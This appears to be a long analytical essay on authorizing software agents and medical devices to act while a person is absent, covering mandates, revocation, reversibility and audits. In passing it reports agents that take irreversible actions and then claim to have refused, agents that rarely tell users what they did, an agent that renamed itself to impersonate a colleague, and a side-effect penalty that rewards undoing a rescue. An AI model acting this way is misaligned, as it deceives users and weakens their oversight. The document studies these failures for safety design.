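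So if the mailbox owner's agent accepts her landlord's new rent overnight, she can't escape the agreement just by showing that she was asleep. Kadaboina (2026) goes further in *Anumati*, writing that contracts formed by electronic agents bind the person behind them, even without that person's awareness. That overstates section 14, which provides only that a contract *may* be formed and leaves its terms to other law. The mailbox owner could still argue that she never authorized her agent to discuss rent, but she would be in a bad position because the landlord would already have a written acceptance.

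Kadaboina also points out that online services change their terms while agents keep using them under the old terms. Asking people to accept new terms does little good by itself. In a system Kadaboina once built for a consumer company, the median time on the acceptance screen was under four seconds. *Anumati* proposes that agents record which version of a service's terms they accepted, and that this consent can lapse automatically when the terms change. An agent could also dispute one clause and lose access only to the functions that depend on it. This is a sensible way to handle routine changes, but the software is still agreeing on a person's behalf. If the new terms add a fee or let the service share her data, the agent should ask her.

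### An authorization to rebook a flight

A usable authorization needs a purpose, lists of permitted and forbidden acts, limits, conditions, an expiry time, a stand-in, a rule for unforeseen cases and a way to withdraw it. Suppose the mailbox owner has a flight to Chicago at 9 a.m. on Wednesday and a meeting there at 3 p.m., and the forecast is for storms. Before she goes to bed on Tuesday, she gives her agent these instructions.

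| Part | Her instructions |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Get me to my 3 p.m. meeting in Chicago on Wednesday |
| Permitted acts | Search for flights, hold a seat, and exchange my ticket for another flight |
| Forbidden acts | Do not buy a separate ticket, accept a refund or voucher, or change my hotel or return flight |
| Limits | One exchange, for at most $200 extra, on a flight that leaves after 8 a.m. and lands by 1:30 p.m. |
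| Conditions | Exchange the ticket only if the airline cancels my flight or delays it by more than two hours |
| Expiry | 7 a.m. on Wednesday, or as soon as you have made the exchange |
| Stand-in | My brother works nights and can approve up to $500 extra. If he doesn't answer within 15 minutes, ring my phone |
| Unforeseen cases | If these instructions don't cover something important, spend nothing and give up nothing. Hold a seat if that is free, then ring my phone |
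| Withdrawal | My brother or I can text "stop". Cancel whatever is still pending, and tell us what has already gone through |

The list of forbidden acts matters because an agent trying to help could treat a new hotel booking as part of booking a new flight. The stand-in is useful only because he will be awake, so naming her husband, who will be asleep too, would have added nothing.

In the first test, the airline cancels her flight at 1 a.m. and offers a 10 a.m. flight that lands at 11:30 for $80 extra. The agent exchanges the ticket. It can also choose an aisle seat for her. The instructions don't mention this, but it is plainly part of the job.

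In the second case, the only flight that would get her there in time costs $340 extra. The agent holds a seat and asks her brother, who approves the purchase. The agent might have predicted with great confidence that she would pay $340 to make the meeting, but she had set the limit at $200 and left decisions above it to her brother.

She didn't foresee the third event. The airline cancels the flight and offers the $80 seat, but an email that arrived at midnight says the meeting has moved to next week. The exchange meets every limit and condition she set, so a program that checked only those would accept it. But the exchange would no longer serve her purpose, and accepting it might cost her a refund she could claim. The agent should call her, and hold the seat in the meantime if that's free. She may have another reason to go to Chicago, so the agent shouldn't give up the trip for her either.

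This only works if the agent recognizes that the email matters. A simple program can reliably check a price or a landing time, but connecting a message about a meeting to the purpose of a flight takes judgment, and a language model may get it wrong. It is safest to let the stated purpose narrow what the agent may do, but never widen it. An agent that misjudges the purpose might then wake her unnecessarily, but it couldn't use the purpose to justify buying a $900 ticket.

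### Mandates for an absent buyer

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lets a shop's computer check part of such an authorization. Google announced it in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops authentication standards. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives two examples of purchases made in the buyer's absence: a pair of shoes when the price falls below $100, and two concert tickets near the stage for no more than $1,000.

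A purchase of this kind has four steps, according to AP2's *Flow Examples* and the documentation:

1. The user describes the task, and the agent repeats back what it understands.
2. A trusted screen shows the user the terms. The screen must run on ordinary fixed code, because a language model could misstate them. The user approves with a fingerprint, for example, which creates two signed "open" mandates, one for the goods and one for the payment.
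3. The user leaves. When the agent finds a suitable purchase, it signs "closed" mandates for that exact basket and price.
4. The merchant checks the basket against the user's terms for the goods, and the company that supplies the payment details checks the terms for the payment. Either can bring the user back to approve the purchase directly.

The terms can be exact. In one example, the user wants one pair of shoes, in either red or blue, and one pair of socks. A basket with both colors of shoes fails the check, and so does a basket without the socks. If a merchant's software doesn't recognize one of the user's conditions, AP2's *Agent Authorization* requires the software to treat that condition as unmet. The agent can't use an open mandate at a second shop unless the first has rejected the purchase.

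AP2 has a great advantage over the flight instructions because someone other than the agent enforces the limits. But it can enforce only conditions that both sides' software can process. The documentation defines conditions for a list of merchants and a list of items, so the mailbox owner could list every flight she would accept. To authorize "any flight that lands by 1:30", she would need a new type of condition that the airline also supports.

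Unlike the flight authorization, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* names no stand-in and describes no step for withdrawing an open mandate early. It relies on expiry instead, and recommends the shortest period in which the agent can finish the task. A sample mandate lasts one hour. That is enough for a purchase the agent can make right away, but a buyer waiting for a price drop may need a mandate that lasts weeks, and circumstances can change a lot in that time.

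A signed mandate also doesn't oblige a business to deal with the buyer's agent. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, argue that online platforms should have to accept agents that meet verifiable standards, such as clear authorization and a way to revoke it, but should remain free to refuse others. They support this with an economic model and illustrative simulations, not data from real platforms. For now, an airline might turn away the mailbox owner's agent, in which case the agent should ring her.

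### A valid credential can outlive its purpose

Suppose a woman signs a mandate for the shoes, then buys the same pair in a shop three days later and forgets about the agent. A week after that, the agent finds them online for $95. Her mandate is genuine and hasn't expired, and the merchant and price are acceptable, so every check passes and the agent buys her a second pair.

As a credential, the mandate proves that she gave permission, but it can't prove that the permission still reflects what she wants. Bucci and colleagues describe the same problem with access tokens, the pieces of data that let an agent into an account. When a system renews a token at three in the morning, it does not renew the task the user set at nine. They use "ghost execution" for actions that a valid credential still allows after the reason for them has gone.

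Under one proposal, the system would check the person's state and also check, at the moment of each action, whether the authorization still stands, whether the action still serves the original purpose, and whether everyone in the chain from the user to the last program had the authority they passed on. Agency law also tests authority at the time of the action, but a human agent can be expected to notice changed circumstances, while a computer needs someone to build the check.

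The check on purpose is the hardest to build. Bucci and colleagues acknowledge that current systems record that a person consented but not why, and that there is no standard format for recording the reason. Even a perfect record wouldn't have helped the woman with two pairs of shoes, because the agent had no information about her trip to the shop. Bucci and colleagues regard a fixed expiry date as a practical backstop for cases like this. In principle, authority should end as soon as nothing justifies it, but an expiry date limits the damage when nobody notices that the justification has gone.

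Approvals for single actions can become outdated in the same way. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) distinguish a grant, which gives an agent part of the user's authority for a task, from an approval, which confirms one sensitive step. They describe an assistant that prepares a report and queues it for delivery. If the recipient's contact details change or the user withdraws approval before the assistant sends the report, the earlier approval may no longer apply, so the system has to check again when sending it.

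### A new permission for each run

*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) proposes AgentBound, a system that builds some of this checking into agents that run on a schedule. The user signs a standing delegation, which names the agent and sets the widest range of actions it may ever take, how often it runs and a final expiry date. The agent can't act on the delegation directly. At the start of each run, the system uses the delegation to issue a short-lived permission for that run only.

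For example, the mailbox owner might sign a delegation that lasts 90 days. At eleven each night, the system would issue a permission that covers that night's mail and expires at seven. It would also fetch the latest version of her rules, so if she added "never discuss my rent" at dinner, the rule would apply that night without her having to authorize the agent again. Anyone who got hold of the night's permission could use it only until seven.

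Before each action, AgentBound checks the permission, the user's rules and the website's description of what the action does and whether it is reversible. It then applies the strictest result. In one example, an advertising agent has permission to launch a campaign, but its owner's rules require review, so a person must approve the launch first. That approval can satisfy the owner's rule, but it can't override a refusal that comes from the permission itself.

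Kaul and colleagues have designed a benchmark for AgentBound but haven't reported any results, so nobody knows how often AgentBound would block good actions or let bad ones through. AgentBound also refreshes the user's rules without checking on the user's condition. If the mailbox owner fell seriously ill in the first week, her rules would stay the same and the system could keep issuing a new permission every night for almost three months. Adding Bucci and colleagues' check on the person's state would help. So would a shorter delegation, with a renewal request that lists a few things the agent did in the past month, since she is more likely to read that than another page of terms.

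### When a strict check stops useful work

Bucci and colleagues want systems to refuse an action unless they can confirm that the agent still has authority. In the flight example, this requirement could defeat the purpose of the authorization. If the server that stores the mailbox owner's rules is down at 1 a.m., the agent can't confirm its authority, so it does nothing, and by morning someone else has the last seat. A check that required her reply would fail every night because she is asleep.

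They do allow exceptions for emergencies, for safety-critical systems and for cases where refusing would cost more than continuing. Designers have to choose and justify these exceptions in advance. A rough calculation shows how much the right choice can vary. Let *p* be the chance that the authority has lapsed, *H* the harm of acting if it has, and *B* the benefit lost by stopping if it hasn't. On average, continuing does less harm than stopping when:

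*p* · *H* < (1 − *p*) · *B*, or equivalently *p* < *B* / (*B* + *H*)

Suppose that missing the meeting would cost the mailbox owner $500 and an unwanted exchange would cost her $80. The agent should then continue unless the chance that her authorization has lapsed is above 86%. The midnight email about the meeting could easily raise the chance that high, but a broken server is hardly any evidence of a lapse. If the agent is instead about to accept a lease that would cost her $10,000 if she didn't want it, and waiting until morning would cost her $100, it should stop if there is even a 1% chance that her authorization has lapsed.

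These figures are invented, and nobody can measure *p* precisely. They also leave out that the decision is hers. A designer can use this kind of reasoning to suggest defaults, but the user should choose, before she goes to bed, which actions may continue when a check fails. Those could include holding a free seat, but not signing anything.

### Why "stop" may not stop everything

In agency law, a principal can usually withdraw authority at any time, even after promising not to, but the withdrawal takes effect only when the agent has notice of it. A third party who reasonably believes the agent is still authorized may still be able to hold the principal to a deal after that, so a careful principal also tells the people the agent deals with. New Hampshire's statute similarly protects people who act in good faith under a power of attorney without actually knowing that it has ended.

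A software agent may have passed its work to a dozen other programs before the user changes her mind. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) explains why the usual signs that an agent has stopped are not enough.

| What the user sees | What may still go ahead |
|---|---|
| The agent acknowledges the command to stop | Tasks it has already handed to other services |
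| The agent's program closes | Queued messages, scheduled jobs and reservations held elsewhere |
| The account provider cancels the agent's access token | Work that other services accepted earlier, or that uses a different credential derived from the token |

Their main example is a remote worker, a program that carries out jobs for others, which acts under two separate authorizations, A and B. Suppose the mailbox owner gave authorization A and her husband gave B, and both use the same booking service. The worker has made a reservation under A and has a message in its queue to confirm it. The mailbox owner then withdraws A. Her agent acknowledges the command, its token stops working and its program closes, but the message is still in the queue, so the worker can pick it up and turn the reservation into a purchase.

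Shutting down the worker would prevent the purchase, but it would also cancel her husband's bookings. If it keeps running, it could finish her purchase using his permission. Zhu and Wang want to end everything that depends on A except what B independently supports. They call this "root-scoped quiescence". The root is the original authorization, and it is quiescent when it can no longer cause anything new.

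The method starts by permanently recording that A has ended, so nobody can issue new permissions under it. Next, every service that could make a lasting change, such as charging a card, starts rejecting later actions that rely on A. The services then account for everything still outstanding, including messages in transit between them. These messages are easy to miss, because if the sender reports just before sending one and the recipient reports just before receiving it, both can accurately report that they have nothing outstanding. Any job that is to continue under B needs a new check that B alone covers it.

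The system then gives one of three verdicts. "Quiescent" means it has accounted for everything and A can have no further effect. "Not quiescent" means it has found something still active. "Indeterminate" means it can't determine which, perhaps because a service didn't respond. Waiting longer never turns an indeterminate verdict into a quiescent one.

Zhu and Wang tested a working version on 17 cases. In two, the program received and acknowledged only a command to cancel, and an action it had already scheduled still went ahead. A scheduled action also went ahead in a case where the authorization had ended but the barrier was missing. When the authorization had ended and the barrier was in place, the system rejected the late action each time, including after a restart and when a second program tried to act on an out-of-date record. All 17 cases, including those where the action went ahead,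 came out as expected. A separately written checker produced the same results and caught all 44 records the researchers deliberately altered.

These results show that the mechanism works as its designers intended, but they provide little evidence about real airlines, banks and mail providers, because the whole test ran locally, the "actions" were harmless records, and no outside company took part. If a company offered no way to block an action or find out whether it is pending, the verdict would remain "indeterminate", however good the rest of the system was. A "quiescent" verdict does not mean that anything has been undone, so an exchange that the airline accepted before its barrier went up would still stand.

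Agents could use the system's three verdicts without adopting the full system. If the mailbox owner texts "stop" at 1:15, "Stopped" is a poor reply when the agent has only closed its own program. It would be more useful to tell her that the airline accepted the exchange at 1:14, or that the hotel hasn't confirmed dropping a request.

### Implants and anesthetics can't simply expire

An email agent or a headband that plays sounds can usually just stop when it loses its authority, but a propofol pump can't. Most parts of the flight authorization also apply to medical devices, but expiry, withdrawal and the rule for unforeseen cases have to work differently.

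| Part | Automated anesthetic | Adaptive implant for Parkinson's disease |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Keep this patient unconscious for this operation | Control this patient's movement symptoms |
| Limits | Maximum dose and rate of change | The clinician's upper and lower limits on the current |
| Expiry | When the operation ends or a clinician takes over, whatever the time | A review date that leads to an appointment |
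| Stand-in | The anesthesiologist in the room | The clinic, with a relative who can report changes |
| Unforeseen cases | Alert the anesthesiologist and continue at a preset rate | Return to the earlier continuous settings and alert the clinic |
| Withdrawal | The patient can refuse the machine beforehand. During surgery, the anesthesiologist can turn off automatic control | The patient can return to the continuous settings at any time |

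In both cases, the authority to adjust the treatment can end while the treatment continues. The flight agent's rule for unforeseen cases was to spend nothing and give up nothing, which works because waiting is usually harmless. An anesthetized patient has no equivalent safe default, because giving no drug is dangerous, so she needs a person present who can decide what to do next.

Authority can also lapse in stages. *PAP (2026)*, a draft protocol for software agents, describes signed mandates that expire and permit nothing they don't list. The project page from Baur Software adds four stages, in which an agent starts with full powers, then loses some of its power to make changes, then can only read, and finally can do nothing. The user can see this happening and isn't surprised by a sudden cutoff.

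The gradual approach would suit an implant, except for its last stage. Suppose the man with Parkinson's disease misses his yearly review because he is in hospital with a broken hip. If his implant shut down, he might be unable to move. It would be better if the clinic and the maker first lost the power to widen the limits on the current or install an update that changes how the device decides, and the clinic had to contact him. The implant would keep working within limits he has already tried. If several attempts to reach him failed, a clinician could consider whether the continuous settings were safer, knowing that they might suit him less well than they used to.

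Withdrawing a system's authority doesn't always end the effects of what it has already done. When an anesthesiologist turns off a drug pump's automatic control, the propofol already in the patient's body keeps acting, much as a queued booking can remain in place after a command to stop.

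## When should a system act only in ways that can be undone?

Someone who is absent can't stop an unwanted act before it takes effect. Her options when she finds out depend on the act's reversibility, which is how fully someone can restore the earlier state, within what time, and with how much effort or money. A reversible act leaves most of the decision open until she returns.

Being able to undo an action matters less when the person it affects is watching. If a mailbox owner sees her agent about to delete a folder, she can stop it, but while she is asleep, a backup may be her only protection.

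### Stopping, restoring and compensating

"Undo" can mean stopping an action, restoring the earlier state, or compensating someone for a loss. Suppose the agent wrongly gives up the mailbox owner's seat on a flight to Chicago. Stopping the agent would keep it from cancelling her hotel too, but she would still have no seat. The airline could restore her seat. If the plane is now full, it could compensate her with $300, but she would still miss her meeting.

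Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose a scale for software agents that reflects these differences.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing, because the action changes nothing outside the agent | Act |
| Restorable | Putting back a saved copy | Act, then notify the user |
| Compensable | A further step, at a known and limited cost, to a result the user accepts as equivalent | Ask, or use a budget the user approved in advance |
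| Hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time |
| Irreversible | Nothing works, as when an outsider has received private information | Never act without explicit authorization |

An action is restorable only if someone saved the whole earlier state, the agent already has the authority to restore it, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. Sending an email therefore counts as irreversible even if the agent deletes the email a minute later.

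Waghmare and Sufi applied the scale to 536 tools that agents use. In their draft labels, they judged that 333 tools change nothing and that 115 of the other 203 (57%) act irreversibly. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the labels with an AI's help, half matched the draft, 67 came out more severe and six came out less severe. The disagreements came partly from different assumptions about who might have seen a result, which is hard to tell from a tool's description.

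A change can also be temporary without anyone controlling when it ends. Pugh (2019), in *No going back?*, gives the example of a cold, which passes but not when the patient chooses. He calls a change reversible in the "full-blooded" sense only if someone can control, at least to some extent, when the earlier state returns. During an absence, the stand-in must have that control.

### What each setting can give back

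An anesthesiologist can stop a propofol pump at once, but propofol has no antidote, so the patient wakes only as the drug wears off. The other two drugs that AsisTIVA delivers do have antidotes, naloxone for remifentanil and sugammadex for rocuronium. Flumazenil is the antidote to remimazolam, a newer sedative. *Efficacy and safety of remimazolam tosilate in elderly patients undergoing general anesthesia* reports a trial of 118 patients who had a camera examination of their airways. Patients typically woke in 64 seconds after remimazolam and then flumazenil, compared with 206 seconds after propofol. *Flumazenil reversal of remimazolam-induced sedation* describes a similar comparison in brain operations where the surgeon needs the patient awake partway through. Patients opened their eyes after 54 seconds with remimazolam and flumazenil, and after 99 seconds with propofol.

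Remimazolam's advantage over propofol depends on its antidote, flumazenil. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of the recovery profile of remimazolam with flumazenil and propofol anesthesia*, note that earlier studies consistently found slower recovery after remimazolam than after propofol when patients did not receive flumazenil. An antidote would probably have been most useful with a machine like Sedasys, whose patients sometimes became more deeply sedated than intended. During major surgery, waking a patient quickly would harm her, and if she has already been awake and paralyzed, no antidote can remove the memory.

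A clinician can also switch off a brain stimulator within seconds, so supporters often call the treatment reversible and prefer it to lesioning, in which a surgeon destroys a small area of the brain. Critics reply that the operation to implant the stimulator can damage tissue permanently. Pugh also cites evidence that some benefits persist without stimulation in patients who had received it for more than four and a half years, perhaps because their brains had reorganized. Two patients who received stimulation for chronic pain developed epilepsy.

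Pugh concedes that the treatment as a whole is not fully reversible, but argues that in the short term many of its important effects, good and bad, depend on the current. He thinks this matters more for autonomy than for well-being. A successful lesion would help permanently, with no device to maintain, so a patient who cared only about the result might prefer it. But a patient with a stimulator can find out what the treated state is like before committing to it, which she could not learn from a consent form. Leentjens's patient had experienced both mania and immobility before he chose between them. Meier and D'Sa rely on the same reversibility when they propose checking a patient's decision with the device on and off.

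Undoing an action can still burden the person it affected. A patient who stops deep brain stimulation needs another operation to remove the device or has to keep an inactive one in her body, according to *The Moral Obligation to Prioritize Research Into Deep Brain Stimulation*.

Stopping stimulation abruptly after years of use can be dangerous. Ömercikoğlu Özden, Durmaz Çelik and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Multicenter Analysis of Withdrawal Syndrome in Parkinson’s Disease Patients*, reviewed 210 patients, 28 of whom lost stimulation when the battery shut down or ran out. Most of the 28 had at worst a temporary increase in symptoms, but three needed intensive care for severe withdrawal. The study calls this rare because three is 1.4% of all 210 patients. Among the 28 whose stimulation stopped, the rate is about 11%, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere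 from 2% to 28%.

According to the German guideline *Akinetic crisis and withdrawal syndromes*, which relies on a few case reports, the syndrome begins within hours to days after effective stimulation stops. Adjusting the patient's medication is not enough, and patients recover once effective stimulation resumes. Some have died after a delay in restoring it. Switching off the stimulator would therefore not return the man with Parkinson's disease to his state before the operation, because his disease has progressed and his brain has adapted.

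Researchers can test how many words a sleeper knows in the evening, but they cannot use her score to restore her memory. If replaying some words while she sleeps weakens her memory of others, she can learn them again, provided she realizes she has forgotten them. She cannot relearn a fading memory of her grandmother in the same way. A device that might weaken memories it doesn't replay should therefore replay only vocabulary and similar material.

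Changes to files are much easier to undo, but restoring even a perfect backup can cause harm. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file and a second writer then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy erased the second writer's work in all four versions of the test. A merge that removed only the agent's edit preserved that work each time. If both had changed the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. Someone returning after a night away needs this selective undo because other people may have been working in the meantime.

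A system can't tell from an action's name whether the action can be undone. When the researchers closed a browser tab and reopened it, unsaved text in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Unsaved text in a rich text editor was lost in all three browsers.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's context, which software can always cut back to an earlier point, from the agent's changes to the outside world, only some of which it can reverse. It cannot, for example, make a recipient forget a message. Opening a web page can also leak information, even though it seems only to read, because the page's address may contain private data. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded agent runs through a check that treated web visits as possible leaks. It would have asked the user before all 29 of the attack actions they could identify, compared with 18 for a check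 that looked only for changes. In 1,209 ordinary runs, the stricter check raised the number of requests from 1,895 to 1,904.

### Wait, ask or act

Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, a program that read an incoming email and estimated the chance that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. Based on that estimate and the likely benefits and harms of each option, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. The user was at the desk and could quickly correct a bad guess. When the user is absent, the calculation also needs to include how much she can undo when she returns.

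Suppose the mailbox owner has told her agent to book a hotel room if it finds a good price. At three in the morning, a hotel she has been considering offers her $20 off a $500 room if she pays before six.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Chance that she would approve | 0.9 |
| *d* | What she loses if the agent waits | $20 |
| *h* | Harm if the agent acts and she didn't want it | $500 |
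| *r* | Share of that harm she can undo | 0, or 0.95 with a refund |
| *c* | Cost of undoing it | $0, or $5 with a refund |
| *k* | Cost of asking her now | Depends on how much she minds being awake |

The loss from waiting can't be larger than the benefit of acting, and it is often much smaller. If a system waits to book a room until the user wakes up, for example, she can still book it in the morning and would lose only the discount.

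Count waiting as zero. If the agent acts and she would have approved, she gains *d*. If she would not have approved, she pays *c* to undo the booking and is left with the part of the harm she can't undo, (1 − *r*)*h*. Acting beats waiting when:

*p* · *d* > (1 − *p*) · (*c* + (1 − *r*) · *h*)

Asking gets her the discount if she wants the room and avoids the harm if she doesn't, but it costs *k* either way, so it is worth *p* · *d* − *k*. Asking is better than waiting when *k* is smaller than the left side of the inequality, and better than acting when *k* is smaller than the right side, so it is the best option when *k* is smaller than both.

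| | No refund | 95% refund, $5 fee |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain from acting | 0.9 × $20 = $18 | 0.9 × $20 = $18 |
| Expected harm from acting | 0.1 × $500 = $50 | 0.1 × ($5 + $25) = $3 |
| Better choice without asking | Wait | Act |
| Ask instead if that costs less than | $18 | $3 |
| Chance of approval needed to act | Above 96% | Above 60% |

The refund changes the answer even though the agent is no better at guessing what she wants. But she has to be able to claim it. If free cancellation ends at seven and she wakes at eight, *r* is zero for her.

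A user can undo an action only if she knows the system took it. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes agents that take an irreversible action and then claim to have refused. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) repeated some of its tests with a reversible action in place of an irreversible one. Four of the 13 agents acted more often in one test, by 21 to 44 percentage points, and three acted more often in another. In a third test, 12 agents acted, and 11 of them told the user in at most half of the runs in which they acted. Making an action reversible can therefore lead an agent to act more often without protecting the user, so designers should rely on reversibility only if the agent reliably reports what it did.

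The figures in the hotel example are illustrative. *POLAR* (2026) proposes a similar score based on the type of action. An action with a true inverse keeps its full score. One that the agent can only compensate for loses part of it, to reflect what the user doesn't get back, and one with an external side effect scores zero. The system rejects actions that score below a threshold.

### Why a full refund is not consent

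Someone who regards consent as a right could reject this reasoning. If the agent acts when the probability of consent is *p* = 0.9, one user in ten would have refused, and a refund doesn't change the fact that the agent made the decision for that user. Pugh mentions that after any treatment it will always be true that the patient had it, and sets this aside as trivial. It is trivial when comparing two operations, but it matters a great deal to a patient who never agreed to either.

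The problem is clearest when students practice pelvic examinations on anesthetized patients. An examination may leave no physical trace, so a designer who counted only lasting damage would set *h* close to zero and conclude that the students could go ahead. Counting the violation itself as a large harm that no later step can reduce would correct the calculation. But a large enough benefit to the students could then outweigh that harm, and a right is supposed to prevent that.

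The calculation is useful only for choosing among actions the person has already authorized. The mailbox owner asked her agent to book a room, so it can use the refund terms to decide whether to book now or wait. If she had told it to spend nothing, it should wait even if the hotel promised a full refund and she would almost certainly approve. The usual exception is an emergency in which the person could die if the system waits.

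### Outboxes, snapshots and rewinds

In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed that people check an agent's results after it acts, because results are often easier to judge than plans. To make this safe, their software offered an undo function where possible, for example by keeping a copy of an email before deleting it. For actions that could not be undone, such as sending an email, it limited the possible damage by restricting the agent's permissions. A user might accept the risk of an agent sending a pizza to the wrong address, but deny it access to their bank account.

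*Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found that only 27 offered any way to roll back a change. None reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it required. Two systems from 2026 provide some measurements.

In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe a system that delays when actions take effect. It makes file changes in a separate copy, holds outgoing messages in an outbox, and examines the task as a whole before releasing anything. For example, an agent investigating a fault might read a log that contains a password, summarize it and post the summary to colleagues. Each step looks harmless, but together they could leak the password.

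The researchers tested their system, Cordon, on 45 risky tasks they had built. An agent without protection carried out the forbidden action in all 45. Methods modeled on existing defenses stopped the action in time in 14 tasks, and Cordon stopped it in all 45. In a separate test of recovery, the agent could resume its work after all 15 rollbacks. An ordinary restore with Git, a common tool for tracking versions of code, left a median of 73 differences in the files, and the agent could not resume in any of the 15 trials. Because the researchers both chose the risks and designed the system, Cordon would probably do less well against risks they didn't anticipate. It also can't control effects it doesn't detect, such as those of an unsupported plugin.

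Staging suits an absent user because discarding a draft is much easier than retracting a sent message. But by default, Cordon releases messages when they pass its checks, even if the mailbox owner is asleep. The outbox should hold anything unusual until she wakes, unless the delay would harm her more than a mistake would.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves an agent's context and files at every decision, so that the agent can return to an earlier point when it gets stuck. The agent chooses the point and keeps a summary of what went wrong. The researchers retried 50 failed runs from the point of failure. Agents that could rewind recovered in 30% of them, compared with 8% for agents that could only continue. On the full set of engineering tasks, rewinding raised one model's success rate from 62.2% to 87.8%.

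A rewind has to return the agent's context and its files to the same point. When the researchers rewound the context but not the files, the success rate fell to 43.9%, lower than with no rewinding, presumably because the agent planned for files that had since changed. These agents also received an automatic message when their work failed a test, whereas the mailbox owner's agent gets none when it misjudges a reply.

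AgentRewind cannot undo anything outside its folder of files, and other evidence suggests that this is a serious limit. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to analyze 95 failed runs by teams of agents. Restoring the agents' own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agents would have followed again.

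They also describe an agent that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for information. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited for 81 turns. Rewinding the agent would have ended the waiting, but the account would have kept its new name. A rewound agent may also repeat a payment because its restored context contains no record of the first one. The system should keep a list of completed outside actions and preserve that list during a rewind.

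### Penalties for lasting side effects

Designers can also use reinforcement learning to train an agent to avoid lasting changes. A designer who rewards an agent for crossing a room quickly may forget to mention the vase in its path. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the reward when the agent's actions make other situations harder to reach:

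total reward = task reward − β · penalty

penalty = (1/*N*) · Σ max(*R*_baseline(*s*) − *R*_now(*s*), 0)

*N* is the number of possible situations, and *R* measures how easily the agent can reach situation *s*, from 0 (impossible) to 1. The baseline is the situation used for comparison, such as how things would be if the agent had done nothing. The designer chooses β, the weight of the penalty. Suppose there are ten situations, all within reach if the agent does nothing, and four of them need an intact vase. Breaking the vase produces a penalty of 0.4, so the agent should walk around it. An agent making an omelette has to break eggs, but a large enough reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty.

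Under a simpler penalty that depends only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline, an agent that has broken one vase gets no extra penalty for breaking 99 more. Relative reachability avoids this problem, but the choice of baseline can still lead to strange behavior.

| The agent compares the present with | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| How things were at the start | In a sushi restaurant, it takes a dish off the conveyor belt because a customer is about to eat it, which is irreversible |
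| How things would be if it had never acted | It saves a vase from falling off a belt, collects its reward and puts the vase back to fall |
| How things would be without its latest step | It opens the front door to go shopping and has no reason to close it, so the wind knocks over a vase |

Krakovna and colleagues favor the last baseline, with an adjustment for delayed effects, because it removes the incentives to interfere with the customer and to put the vase back. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) discuss the open-door problem and conclude that none of the baselines lets an agent clean up after itself without also letting it undo its own useful work.

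Attainable utility preservation, introduced in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), penalizes an action that changes how well the agent could pursue a range of other goals. In the simple environments described in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), even randomly chosen goals were enough to prevent side effects. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) list three weaknesses of the original method: it has to calculate how well the agent could achieve each goal, provides no principled way to set the weight of the penalty, and guarantees nothing about how often harm occurs.

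Their own method replaces the goals with scores from several overseers, which can be weaker AI models, and compares each action with a cautious default. The weight λ changes after every action:

λ_new = λ_old + η · (loss − α)

Here α is the rate of bad outcomes that the user will tolerate, and η sets the size of each adjustment. The system becomes more cautious after a bad outcome and less cautious after a good one. Over time, the rate of bad outcomes approaches α or falls below it, as it did in tests on coding tasks and text-based games. This is useful for small, frequent mistakes, but it protects much less against a single irreversible one, because the system becomes more cautious only after someone has noticed the harm.

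Reachability and attainable utility measure what the agent can still do, which may differ from what its user can still do. If an agent moves a user's files to a server that only the agent can access, the agent can still move them back, but the user can't.

### When waiting does the lasting harm

All these penalties need a safe default, and designers usually choose doing nothing. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent driving on a highway will probably crash if it does nothing, and they call the design of safe defaults for continuous tasks an open problem. Doing nothing is also unsafe for a propofol pump, so its fallback is a preset dose.

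If an epilepsy implant detects the start of a seizure and waits for permission, the patient may fall and injure her head, and no later burst of current can undo the injury. Suppose a seizure is a hundred times as bad for her as an unnecessary burst. By the same calculation as for the hotel room, the implant should act if there is more than about a 1% chance that she would want it to. A second or two is too little time to ask her, but she and her doctor can choose beforehand how readily the device responds.

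The man with Parkinson's disease faces a similar choice, but has more time to make it. If nobody replaces the battery in his stimulator, the stimulation will eventually stop, possibly when he can't call for help. Replacing it early means having an irreversible operation sooner than necessary, but he can agree to it while he is well enough to think it over.

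## How can actions be audited afterward, and can later approval replace consent?

Someone who was absent during an action can undo it or object to it only after she learns about it. Suppose the mailbox owner's agent accepts her landlord's offer of a new lease at 3:10 a.m., for $2,400 a month. She wakes at seven to a message from the agent that reads "Rent settled." Before she decides what to do, she needs an audit, an examination of a past action based on evidence that someone can check.

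| Question | Where to find the answer | Answer in this case |
|---|---|---|
| What information did the agent have? | The landlord's email, as it arrived | An offer of a two-year lease, open until Friday |
| What did it do? | The mail server's copy of the reply | Accepted in writing |
| Under what authority? | Her instruction and settings at 3:10 | "Handle routine requests" |
| Which software acted? | Version numbers of the model and its rules | A model the company had updated two days earlier |
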